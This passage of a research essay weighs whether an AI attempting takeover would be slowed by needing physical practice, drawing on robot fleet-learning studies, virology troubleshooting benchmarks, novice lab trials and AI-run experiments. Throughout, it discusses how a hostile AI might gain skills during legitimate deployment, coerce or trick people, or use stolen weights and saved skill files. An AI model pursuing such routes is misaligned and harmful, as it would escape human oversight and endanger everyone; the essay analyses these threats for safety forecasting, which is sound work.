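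Reed calls this "great news", though he admits that readers should allow for some wishful thinking. If he is right, an AI that improved itself in private could not suddenly emerge having mastered everything. He expects it to do about as well as he does at Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game for which he plans his strategy for weeks and finds the plan useless about five minutes into play.

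But the same premise supports the early-learning argument. If nobody can get good at running a chip fab without working in one, then any AI that is good at running fabs has already worked in one. A company that wants such an AI has to deploy it first, and people will have given it the practice before it is capable enough to threaten anyone. Reed argues that dangerous skills will arrive later and more publicly than many people expect, while the early-learning argument is about how much an AI still has to learn once it makes a hostile move. Both could be right, in which case people would have more years to prepare but less time to respond after a hostile move.

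Reed was building on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems learn while doing jobs across the economy. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, on the same site, Patel considers what would happen if models updated their weights every day from the work they did. The company with the most users would improve fastest, so developers would feel pressure to release their best models earlier. They might offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their work, and withhold the best models from customers who refused. He expects developers eventually to merge what separate copies have learned into one main model, though he thinks this may be technically harder than updating each copy. If these predictions come true, the experience would be much more likely to end up in a system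 that can also plan, which the early-learning argument requires.

Reed's premise leaves people some protection, because customers will not pay an AI to practise the parts of a takeover that have no civilian use. One commenter on his post added that an AI that had killed everyone would be in an extremely novel situation, where its training on the old world would be useless. "Useless" seems too strong for jobs such as turbine repair, but no permitted job includes practice at running an economy without people.

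*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, directly challenges Reed's premise. Forethought expects AI systems first to become superhuman at AI research, and then to invent ways of learning that need no more examples than a person does. A trained model often fails at an unfamiliar task, but a good learning method usually works in many fields. The AlphaZero method, for example, mastered both chess and Go. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in each job could give such a learner about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who had them.

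That would greatly shorten the practice, but the estimate depends on the whole world cooperating. People would be very unlikely to wear cameras for an AI they were trying to stop, so the recording would have to happen before any hostile move. Even an AI that learns very fast would therefore have a reason to learn during legitimate deployment. Forethought also expects some companies to insist that an AI trained on their data work only for them. Such agreements would keep the skill from other systems, at least until someone broke the agreement or stole the weights.

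### Better reasoning instead of practice

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think a superhuman AI would need much less practice in the first place. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, they accept that even very intelligent systems must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

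They then argue that thinking can replace much of the waiting. A better reasoner may find the answer in old observations, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests at once, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards. It can build equipment that speeds up experiments. Sometimes it can skip the test and design something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

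This challenges Luuk's fixed time per test, which he calls his model's strongest structural commitment. He replies that somebody has to test a new method too, which takes time. He concedes that later tests could then become much faster, which his simulation does not capture. He also argues that experiments that answer several questions at once would add little, because the perfect chooser already uses close to the smallest possible number of tests. This argument is less convincing, because that number is the smallest only if each test settles one idea. If each could settle three, the perfect chooser's nine tests might become three.

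The historical examples in If Anyone Builds It are mixed. Physicists didn't test Einstein's general relativity during an eclipse until 1919, but careful ones could accept it sooner because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had already made the observations they needed. In a fab, the adjustment that stops one machine from causing one problem may never have been recorded, which would leave an AI nothing to reason from. The Human Genome Project is closer to practical work. Its scientists finished only two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule, but they mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. An AI that had those methods from the beginning might have saved far more time.

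Laboratory studies provide some measurements of how much choosing experiments well reduces the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of laboratories in which software selects experiments and machines carry them out. Reference methods needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times. The ratio tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust at once.

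Most of those comparisons were with randomly chosen experiments, and many used tables of old results instead of new physical trials. The software's advantage over people could be small. In a simple problem with one temperature to adjust, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder chemistry problem, 50 expert chemists did better than the software over the first five experiments, but it had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

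These programs are much less capable than the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so a factor of six is not an upper limit. If the AI in the illustration needed only a sixth of the practice, the 100 machines would finish in about a week with no early learning, or in about eight hours with 95 per cent of the practice already done.

Neither saving shortens the 60-day furnace test. To cut this delay, the AI would need to have run the test earlier, find a quicker test that was equally reliable, or risk skipping it. It could also prepare for failure by starting several furnaces with different linings on the same day. If each lining had a 30 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, ten furnaces would give a 97 per cent chance that at least one worked. The AI would still have to wait 60 days, but it would probably not have to repeat the test.

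## Experiments on robots that learn from their own work

The furnace illustration assumed that 100 machines sharing their practice would learn 100 times as fast as one. In 2025 and 2026, robot developers tested how close real machines come to that speedup, in one case with 96 robots.

Developers tend to use "generalization" for different achievements. A robot that has practised packing phones may get better at it, and may also pack them well in a building where nobody has trained it. Neither result means that it could do a job it had never practised, such as replacing the seal on a pump. The early-learning argument depends on robots being able to do at least some unpractised jobs.

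### From imitation to practice

A robot policy is the trained model that turns a robot's camera images and sensor readings into movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models. Developers build these on models trained on images and text so that the robot can take instructions in words.

Training usually starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The person does the task many times while a computer records the images and joint movements. The developer then trains the policy to make the same movements in similar situations. A policy trained only this way can do no better than the person it copies, and it often does worse because a small error puts the robot in a position missing from the recordings. The policy then has no example to follow and makes a larger error.

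Practice can help with both problems. The robot attempts the task by itself, and someone marks each attempt as a success or failure and puts the objects back. The developer retrains the policy on the recorded attempts and sends the new version to the robot, which then collects more data. In fleet learning, many robots contribute to one shared policy.

Retraining is the hard part because a packing attempt may contain thousands of small movements, and a single score at the end does not show which of them helped.

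### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, dealt with this by estimating at every moment how close the robot was to finishing. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a second model to predict from the camera images how many steps remained, with failed attempts counting as extremely long ones. They then scored each stretch of movement by its "advantage":

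advantage = steps predicted before − steps predicted after − steps taken

Suppose the model predicts 1,000 remaining steps, the robot works for 50, and the model then predicts 900. The advantage is 1,000 − 900 − 50 = 50, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the new prediction were 980, perhaps because the robot had dropped a sleeve, the advantage would be −30.

The researchers labelled each movement positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage passed a threshold, and trained the policy on every movement with its label. When the robot works, its instructions include the positive label, so the policy favors movements like those labelled positive in training. In some attempts, an expert took over by teleoperation to correct a mistake, and the researchers always labelled these corrections positive.

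The test robots had two arms with two-jaw grippers. They made double espressos on a commercial machine, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. The final model made more than twice as many espressos per hour as it had before practising. It also more than doubled its rate of folding button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the eleven kinds of laundry. Failures on both tasks fell by about half. Success rates reached 90 per cent or more on everything except the varied laundry.

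The amount of practice was small. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without human corrections. An attempt had to finish within 200 seconds to count as a success. At that length, 300 attempts take about 17 hours of robot time, or a little over four hours on four machines, plus the time to reset the table. The success rate was above 90 per cent after one round, and the second round mostly made the robots faster. Boxes took more practice, with 960 attempts in each round, 360 of them with expert help. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

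These hours cover only the last stage of learning. Physical Intelligence had already trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and had added demonstrations of each test task. A model without that training would have gained much less from a few hours of practice. The early-learning argument describes this situation, where most of the practice is already over.

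### Ninety-six robots in one working day

Researchers at Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the robot maker AgiBot used a much larger fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). They took π0, an older model from Physical Intelligence, and trained it to do five tabletop jobs on AgiBot's two-armed G2 robots. After training on teleoperated demonstrations, its success rate averaged 36.3 per cent. People then watched the robots work and took over when something went wrong, and training on these corrections raised the average to 81.0 per cent.

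In the last stage the robots learned only from their own attempts. People marked the results and reset the tables, but gave no more demonstrations or corrections. The average success rate rose to 97.3 per cent. The table shows the rates before and after this stage, each from 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
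| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

On flowers, the robot had one fewer failure in 120 trials, which could easily be chance. On phone packaging, where it puts five items in a box and closes the lid, failures fell from 25 to two.

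When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searched the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments and used those moments more often in training. If one robot kept getting stuck with the charger half in its slot, the shared policy could learn from another robot that had got the charger in from the same position.

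Without this selection, practice made the robots worse at phone packaging. With 16 robots, the full method raised their result from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent, but drawing evenly on all the successful attempts lowered it to 64.2 per cent. Even with the full method, a group of eight robots ended up worse than they began on phone packaging and stool assembly, perhaps because they had not collected enough successes to cover the ways they failed. Physical Intelligence's method also fell short on phone packaging, which dropped to 75.0 per cent in the researchers' own version with a single round of training. A second round might have helped, as it did with the cardboard boxes.

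Practice during deployment therefore helps only if somebody collects enough of the right records and finds a training method that works on them.

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 on a single day, with an hour off for the operators' lunch. The robots worked a combined 660 hours, equal to about four weeks of nonstop work by one robot. On average, one of the robots lost its connection, ran out of memory or broke down every 22 minutes, but the others kept working, and the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its time to faults. The assumption in the furnace illustration that machines can divide up their practice therefore looks reasonable, at least for tasks that take a few minutes and end in a clear success or failure.

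The study does not show whether the number of robots mattered in itself or only the amount of experience they gathered. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so a fleet of 96 gathered about six times as much experience as a fleet of 16. Sixteen robots practising for six times as long might have done as well. A larger fleet may have encountered more varied problems, but the experiment did not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

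The gain carried over to robots that had not practised, since neither test robot had been used in training. Both were the same model as the training robots, though, and the researchers leave mixed fleets to future work. Even robots of the same model differ in sensor calibration and joint response. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes a partial remedy, in which each humanoid estimates the position of its own hands from its cameras. This let the company move a policy between robots with little downtime.

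The policies also did better than people operating the same robots by remote control, by 23 percentage points on phone packaging. Remote operators are easier to outperform than people packing phones by hand.

The whole fleet stopped when its operators went to lunch, because it needed them to mark the attempts, reset the boxes and watch for accidents. Physical Intelligence's robots needed similar help. An AI that began to practise only after a hostile move would have to coerce or trick people into giving this help, or use robots that could already do the work. During legitimate deployment, developers and customers willingly provide the people.

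### Thirty unfamiliar homes

All of these robots practised and were tested on tables set up for one task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, and defines it as doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Brett Adcock, chief executive of the humanoid-robot company Figure, uses the word similarly. He called it "the holy grail for robotics" and announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test it (Adcock, 2026).

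In each of the 30 homes, a robot running Figure's Helix 2.5 model tidied up toys, folded towels and made a bed. According to Park's (2026) detailed Korean-language account, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the examples it used to teach the chores did not include the toys, towels or bedding in the test. But Figure had taught the robot all three chores elsewhere.

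Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its large collection of recordings of human behavior. For comparison, Figure trained a second policy with the same design and chore examples but without Index. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
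| Put away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9 per cent, although the counts in its chart come to 8.3 per cent. The evaluation was blind, according to ifanr (爱范儿) in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure's previous model had to train on data from the place it would work. In homes it had never entered, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that the previous model reached at a single site, with half as many chore examples.

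GeekPark (极客公园) reported two objections from competitors in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and that this robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who used to run the motion-control company Synapticon, thought the results proved that systems trained by imitation cannot generalize at all, because a system that generalized would work every time.

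Ensslen's standard is too strict. Few human workers would meet it, and a rise from 35 successes to 237 means that a good deal carried over to the new homes. Zhao's point is harder to answer, because small failure rates add up over a long job. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, folding all four in 62 per cent of trials would imply a success rate of about 89 per cent per towel. Sunday Robotics reported folding 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 per cent, although GeekPark warned against comparing the two tests directly. Even at 99 per cent per step, a 50-step repair would be free of mistakes only about 60 per cent of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes can often try again, and Helix 2.5 sometimes stepped back and changed its stance when it was badly placed.

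For the early-learning argument, the source of the improvement matters as much as its size. Index consists of people's experience, so the comparison measures what a robot gains from recordings of human activity and provides little evidence about learning from its own work. *Project Go-Big* describes how Figure had already trained an earlier version of Helix to navigate cluttered rooms using only human video. If this approach keeps improving, an AI could learn much of its physical skill from workers wearing cameras, before many robots had jobs. Forethought's proposal to record 1,000 people in each occupation relies on the same approach.

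### Jobs the robot has never practised

None of these experiments tested a policy on a job it hadn't been trained to do. Physical Intelligence demonstrated every test task to its model first, the Chinese researchers trained separately for each of their five tasks, and Figure used a different version of Helix 2.5 for each chore. Making beds in 30 unfamiliar houses shows that a robot's bed-making is robust, but not whether the robot could do a job it wasn't trained for, such as changing a fuse.

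The Helix comparison does give some evidence of a weaker kind of transfer, where experience of other activities makes a new job easier to learn. ifanr reported that none of the test chores made up more than 1.90 per cent of Index, so most of Index covered other activities. Yet adding it to the same chore examples led to almost seven times as many successes.

Two features of the test may make that transfer look larger than it is. The first is the size of Index, which GeekPark reported was growing by about 35 minutes of human experience per second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9 per cent of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours, so the model may have trained directly on many recordings of towels or beds. The second is that the comparison policy started from random weights, with no earlier training, so some of the improvement might have come from training on almost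 any large collection of images. A better test would remove every recording of the test chores from Index, train a policy on what remained, and compare it with one trained on an equally large collection of other data.

Figure also trained models on a base amount of Index data and on two, four and eight times that amount. With each doubling, the models got better at predicting the robot's next movement, and the fourth result could be extrapolated almost exactly from the first three. Figure presents this as a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and performance. However, a steady fall in prediction errors does not guarantee that the robot will complete steadily more chores, especially unfamiliar ones.

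If broad experience mainly reduces the number of examples needed to learn a new job, the delay remaining after a hostile move depends on how many new jobs the plan involves and how hard it is to get examples of them. Bed-making is easy to demonstrate in a rented house, but restarting a damaged power station offers few chances to collect data, and anyone attempting it would want to avoid failing 300 times.

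A different kind of system might cope better. GeekPark reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 had changed what some roboticists expect from generalization. They were struck less by how fast or steadily it controlled a robot than by how it approached tasks nobody had trained it for. It worked out the goal from context, tried something, looked at the result and corrected itself. Cotra's second answer to Lee, that AI might become good at learning on the job, relies on this ability. GeekPark gave no success rates, so GPT-6's performance is hard to compare with that of the trained policies, but GeekPark's account is the most direct sign in any of these reports of a robot doing work it has never practised.

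### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

A robot that learns a new job may get worse at an old one, because both skills depend on the same weights and training that improves one can weaken the other. Researchers call this forgetting. It could undermine the early-learning argument if a model lost its turbine skills while learning to stack shelves.

The experiments largely avoided forgetting because each used separate versions of the model for separate tasks, so an espresso model did not have to stay good at laundry. Forgetting can also happen during repeated training on a single task. To guard against this, Amin and colleagues went back to the original pre-trained model after each round of practice and trained it on all the data for the task, instead of continuing from the latest version. They found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

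If a developer has stored every version, an AI that controlled the robots could load the turbine version for turbines and the laundry version for laundry. This would work less well for a repair that needed several skills in an unplanned order. For that, the developer could train one general model from scratch on all the old records of the robots' work, as Amin and colleagues propose for their final generalist. Such training needs computing power but no new practice on real machines. Anyone who holds the records can therefore rebuild a forgotten skill, and the records may be as useful to a hostile system as any one set of weights.

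### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, doubts that today's humanoids will ever learn human dexterity by these methods. He argues that dexterity depends on the human hand's roughly 17,000 touch receptors. Developers mostly train robots on images and joint positions. If he is right, even a million hours of such recordings could leave out what a mechanic feels when a bolt starts to cross-thread, and the missing skill would be the somatic kind that Collins described.

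Some developers have started to add touch sensing to their robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, and says they let the robot pick out single pills and dispense exact volumes from a syringe. These are the company's own examples and involve light objects, but they suggest that touch is an engineering problem that companies have a commercial reason to solve.

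The main reply to Brooks is that much useful work does not need a human hand. The espresso and laundry robots had two-jaw grippers. People with numbed fingertips become clumsy, but they can still pick up a full glass by watching it. Some arm amputees farm or weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and provides almost no sense of touch. A factory can also change the job to suit the machine. An automatic screwdriver does not need skin to detect a crossed thread, because the screw's resistance shows up in the motor.

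Teleoperation is another way to check this. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the policy is missing. The same reasoning applies less well to the split hook, because its wearer has decades of experience with objects and can work out what to do when something slips. The example shows what a crude hand makes possible, but not how hard it would be for a policy to learn to use one.

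The reply works best for new production lines, where engineers can choose the parts, the tools and the layout. Even there, a few jobs are still hard to automate. Workers assemble most wire harnesses, the bundles of cable in cars and aircraft, by hand because the cables are floppy and the designs vary. Repair is harder still, because breakdowns happen in equipment that engineers designed for human hands, often in cramped places, and nobody can redesign a machine that has already failed. The people Lee imagined vanishing from the fab mostly did this kind of work. Robots that had spent years on lines built for grippers would be well prepared to run similar lines, but much less prepared to keep existing power stations and chip factories running.

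## Experiments on AI and hands-on laboratory skill

Collins found his clearest cases of tacit knowledge in laboratories, where scientists now use language models for permitted work such as answering questions about failed experiments, coaching beginners, choosing what to test next and, in a few places, controlling a robot arm. These jobs take different abilities, so a model can answer questions better than any human expert and still be slow and clumsy at handling lab equipment through a robot arm.

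### Questions about failed experiments

The best-known test of practical laboratory knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio completed in 2025. *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that supported the work, describes 322 troubleshooting questions, some with original photographs and microscope images. SecureBio designed them to cover tacit and visual knowledge as well as the fundamentals. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect one.

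In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and the model scored 52.0 per cent, higher than every expert who had taken the test. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

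Models that anyone can download do about as well. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the test. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent on these questions, Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52 per cent, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4 per cent.

The strict scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the model and the experts. Suppose a question has seven statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The expert will get the whole question right only 21 per cent of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 92 per cent of the time will get the whole question right 56 per cent of the time. A gap of 12 percentage points on single statements becomes a gap of 35 points on whole questions.

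These results weaken the delay argument's premise that text cannot supply tacit knowledge. Models now seem to have a great deal of relational knowledge about virology, which they learned without laboratory work.

However, Reflection cautions that the test does not directly assess whether anyone could carry out the work. An expert who writes a question has already noticed what went wrong and decided which details matter, but someone at the bench would have to do both before asking a model for help. Most of Collins's laser builders thought their transformer's inductance was insignificant, so they might never have mentioned it to a model.

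### Coaching beginners

A model without hands can still do physical work by instructing people, as in Cotra's example of an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how well this works, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site.

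In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five biology tasks. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access and the other 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

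The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

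Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

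The models did badly as coaches partly because beginners could not tell when the advice was wrong. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI requested the right ones about as often as people without it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if people learn handling best by watching someone do it.

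In the group without AI, 42 of the 76 people managed cell culture with no teacher and at most 156 hours in the laboratory. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Some skills that scientists consider tacit are evidently quick to learn from videos and practice, and such a skill would not delay a hostile AI for long even if the AI had done nothing to acquire it in advance.

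A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a difference in the same direction as the AI group's results. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes ten employees with no laboratory experience attempting a three-day procedure. On their first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished it, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would still occur by chance about one time in four.

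Before the main study, the Los Alamos researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in live video and speech. This setup was closer to the coaching Cotra described, but it made things worse. Participants found it distracting and repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. Current models may coach much better, but the evidence does not yet cover them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still cites the Active Site trial for physical work. It contrasts the trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and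 judge the answers.

The participants learned skills during the trial, but the models did not get better at laboratory work, because nobody retrained them on what happened. The researchers kept the chat logs, though, and a developer with thousands of such logs, matched to results, could train a model to coach people better.

### Choosing the next experiment

GPT-5 had more success when it only chose the experiments and skilled people or well-tested machines carried them out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio to improve a standard two-step procedure for copying DNA. For the first step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds, 44 in total. Scientists tested them and put the best results into the next prompt. For the second step, GPT-5 proposed 13 variations in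 a single round. With the best version of each step, the same amount of starting material gave 79 times as many correct copies.

The five rounds accounted for little of this gain. The first step improved 2.6-fold and the second 36-fold, so most of the gain came from the step on which GPT-5 never saw results. One of its 13 suggestions was good, and people found out which one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can suggest useful changes from what it already knows than that it can learn from laboratory practice.

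The first measurements were also unreliable because the scientists tried each variation only once. When they retested the top eight versions of the first step, many had smaller effects than before.

The second project automated most of the handling too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory where robots run experiments that customers submit online. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell 40 per cent below the best previous result. Software checked each batch first and rejected designs the machines could not carry out. People still handled the reagents and oversaw changes to the procedure, and OpenAI says the practical details need experienced operators.

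Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds over two months to set the record. Each round took nearly three weeks on average, even though the robots ran thousands of mixtures in parallel. More machines would allow more mixtures per round, but each round could start only after the results of the previous one were in, which is the same limit as in the earlier furnace illustration. But many of GPT-5's proposals beat the previous best as soon as it could read the papers and analyse data, so part of the improvement came from reading and better tools.

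In both projects, the lessons GPT-5 drew from the results stayed in written form. People or software put the data into its next prompt, and OpenAI describes no change to its weights. A fresh copy of GPT-5 would have known nothing about the experiments unless somebody gave it the records. OpenAI published an account of the work, so later models may learn some of it from reading it.

The records could also mislead a later model about why something worked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a laboratory test shows whether a result occurred but doesn't test the model's explanation for it. In the Red Queen Bio project, scientists checked part of GPT-5's explanation by leaving out the ingredients it had added. The results got worse, which suggests that the ingredients mattered, but OpenAI still calls the full mechanism a hypothesis.

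Knowing why a recipe works helps to predict where else it will work. The Ginkgo recipes did well in the small, poorly aerated wells that robots use, but reactions often behave differently in test tubes. OpenAI tested only one protein in one system. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem in chemistry, which it calls hidden variables. These include seasonal changes in a laboratory's air that affect results and that scientists mention only in private. A model that learns from the official data will miss them.

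### Handling the equipment

A laboratory's software can be well connected to its machines even if those machines do only a narrow range of physical work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats connection and physical range as separate qualities, and notes that a dexterous robot may be hard to connect to an AI. Ginkgo's laboratory is well connected. Its machines dispense liquids, incubate samples and take measurements, but GPT-5 did not need to learn how to move anything to succeed there.

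The Red Queen Bio project included a small test of physical handling. Engineers built a robot that turned written instructions into movements, and compared its work with that of the scientists. One of GPT-5's modified procedures outperformed the standard one 2.39-fold when people did the work and 2.13-fold when the robot did, but the robot obtained only about a tenth as many copies as the scientists. OpenAI suggests that the robot may have measured liquids less precisely, controlled temperature less well and missed "the nuances of manual cell handling". The robot was good enough to show which procedure was better, which is all GPT-5 needed to choose experiments, but it was worse than the scientists at making the product.

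*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia et al., 2026) tested whether a model could learn some of this handling from its own attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model, controlled a robot arm at a bench with ordinary instruments, including a hot plate that the arm had to set by turning the knob. The model received no demonstrations, and its weights stayed fixed. It wrote programs to move the arm, ran them, and checked its assessment of each step against a camera image or an instrument reading. At the end of each run, it saved useful programs, measurements and written advice in a set of files. The next run began in a new session with only those files carried over.

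One task was to divide water between two dishes. Some liquid is still falling when the arm stops pouring, so the arm has to stop early. On the third run, the model measured the extra liquid and saved a rule to stop 0.8 grams short of the target. It used the rule on the fourth run and changed the margin to 1.2 grams on the fifth. A person would learn this by feel and might struggle to explain it, but the model could write it down because a balance measured how much liquid had arrived. Written notes can therefore record some physical skills, if an instrument measures what a person would judge by feel.

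The saved files made the work faster. From the first to the last run of each repeated task, the time fell by between 22 per cent for heating and 59 per cent for pouring, mostly because the model spent less time on reasoning and programming. Xu and colleagues also repeated one version of each task without the files. Pouring took 10 minutes 15 seconds with the files and 23 minutes 12 seconds without them. Heating took 19 minutes 37 seconds with them and 25 minutes 22 seconds without. The exact ratios are uncertain because each task had only one such comparison.

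The runs without files took about as long as the model's first attempts, which suggests that people could remove the skill by deleting the files. But the model would need only about 13 extra minutes to relearn how to pour. For tasks this simple, it hardly matters whether an AI practises before or after a hostile move. The result fits Cotra's second answer to Lee (that AI may become good at learning unfamiliar jobs) better than her first.

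Early practice would save more time on a long list of harder operations. Xu and colleagues cite another system, WetRobo, that took 2 hours 40 minutes to open an incubator door the first time and 3.5 minutes to open it again. At those speeds, a single robot would need about 33 days to learn and perform 300 operations it had never done, but about 18 hours if it had done them all before. Several robots could finish sooner by dividing the list. WetRobo's developers did not establish whether its programs would still help in a changed setting, whereas the LabApprentice runs changed the target amounts, the positions of objects or the way a vessel faced.

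In their last experiment, Xu and colleagues asked the model to make an electrically conductive gel and measure it, a job of about four hours. The model used 13 of the 14 programs it had saved from the simpler tasks. One of its two gels conducted electricity as well as a gel made by hand from the same recipe, and the other conducted better. This is useful evidence that an AI can combine skills it learned separately, whereas the robots in the previous section used a separately trained policy for each job. However, the researchers had chosen the simpler tasks with the gel in mind. Nobody has shown that files from ordinary laboratory work would contain what is needed for a job that no one had planned.

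People stayed nearby throughout. The researchers wrote the safety software and some initial instructions, and the model had to ask an operator to do anything outside the arm's reach, such as refilling containers, swapping vessels or changing cables. A hostile system would need another robot or a willing person to do those jobs.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, similar system, in which a robot prepared solutions while a language model chose among actions that people had designed. After each trial the system extracted lessons, such as how much acid to add first from a given starting point, and stored them in a memory bank without retraining the model. The stored lessons cut the time needed to bring a solution to the right acidity by 48.2 per cent, and the system's safety checks had to block 60 per cent fewer actions.

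LabEvolver also gradually lowers the score of any lesson that has not helped in a successful trial, and deletes the lesson when its score falls below zero. This keeps the memory small, but it would tend to remove skills that permitted work rarely requires. A likely example is an emergency repair that comes up once in three years. A system might need exactly that skill if the people who normally kept the laboratory running were gone.

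Keeping skill in files also changes which AI can use it. Unlike a robot policy that can only fold laundry, Claude Opus 5.5 can already write software and make plans, and the files supply the experience it lacks. Any copy of the model that has the files could use that experience at once. The copy working in the laboratory has them as part of its job, but a copy elsewhere would have to obtain them. If the laboratory never shared the files with the model's developer, its experience would not enter the next version's weights.

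### Interviews at twelve workplaces

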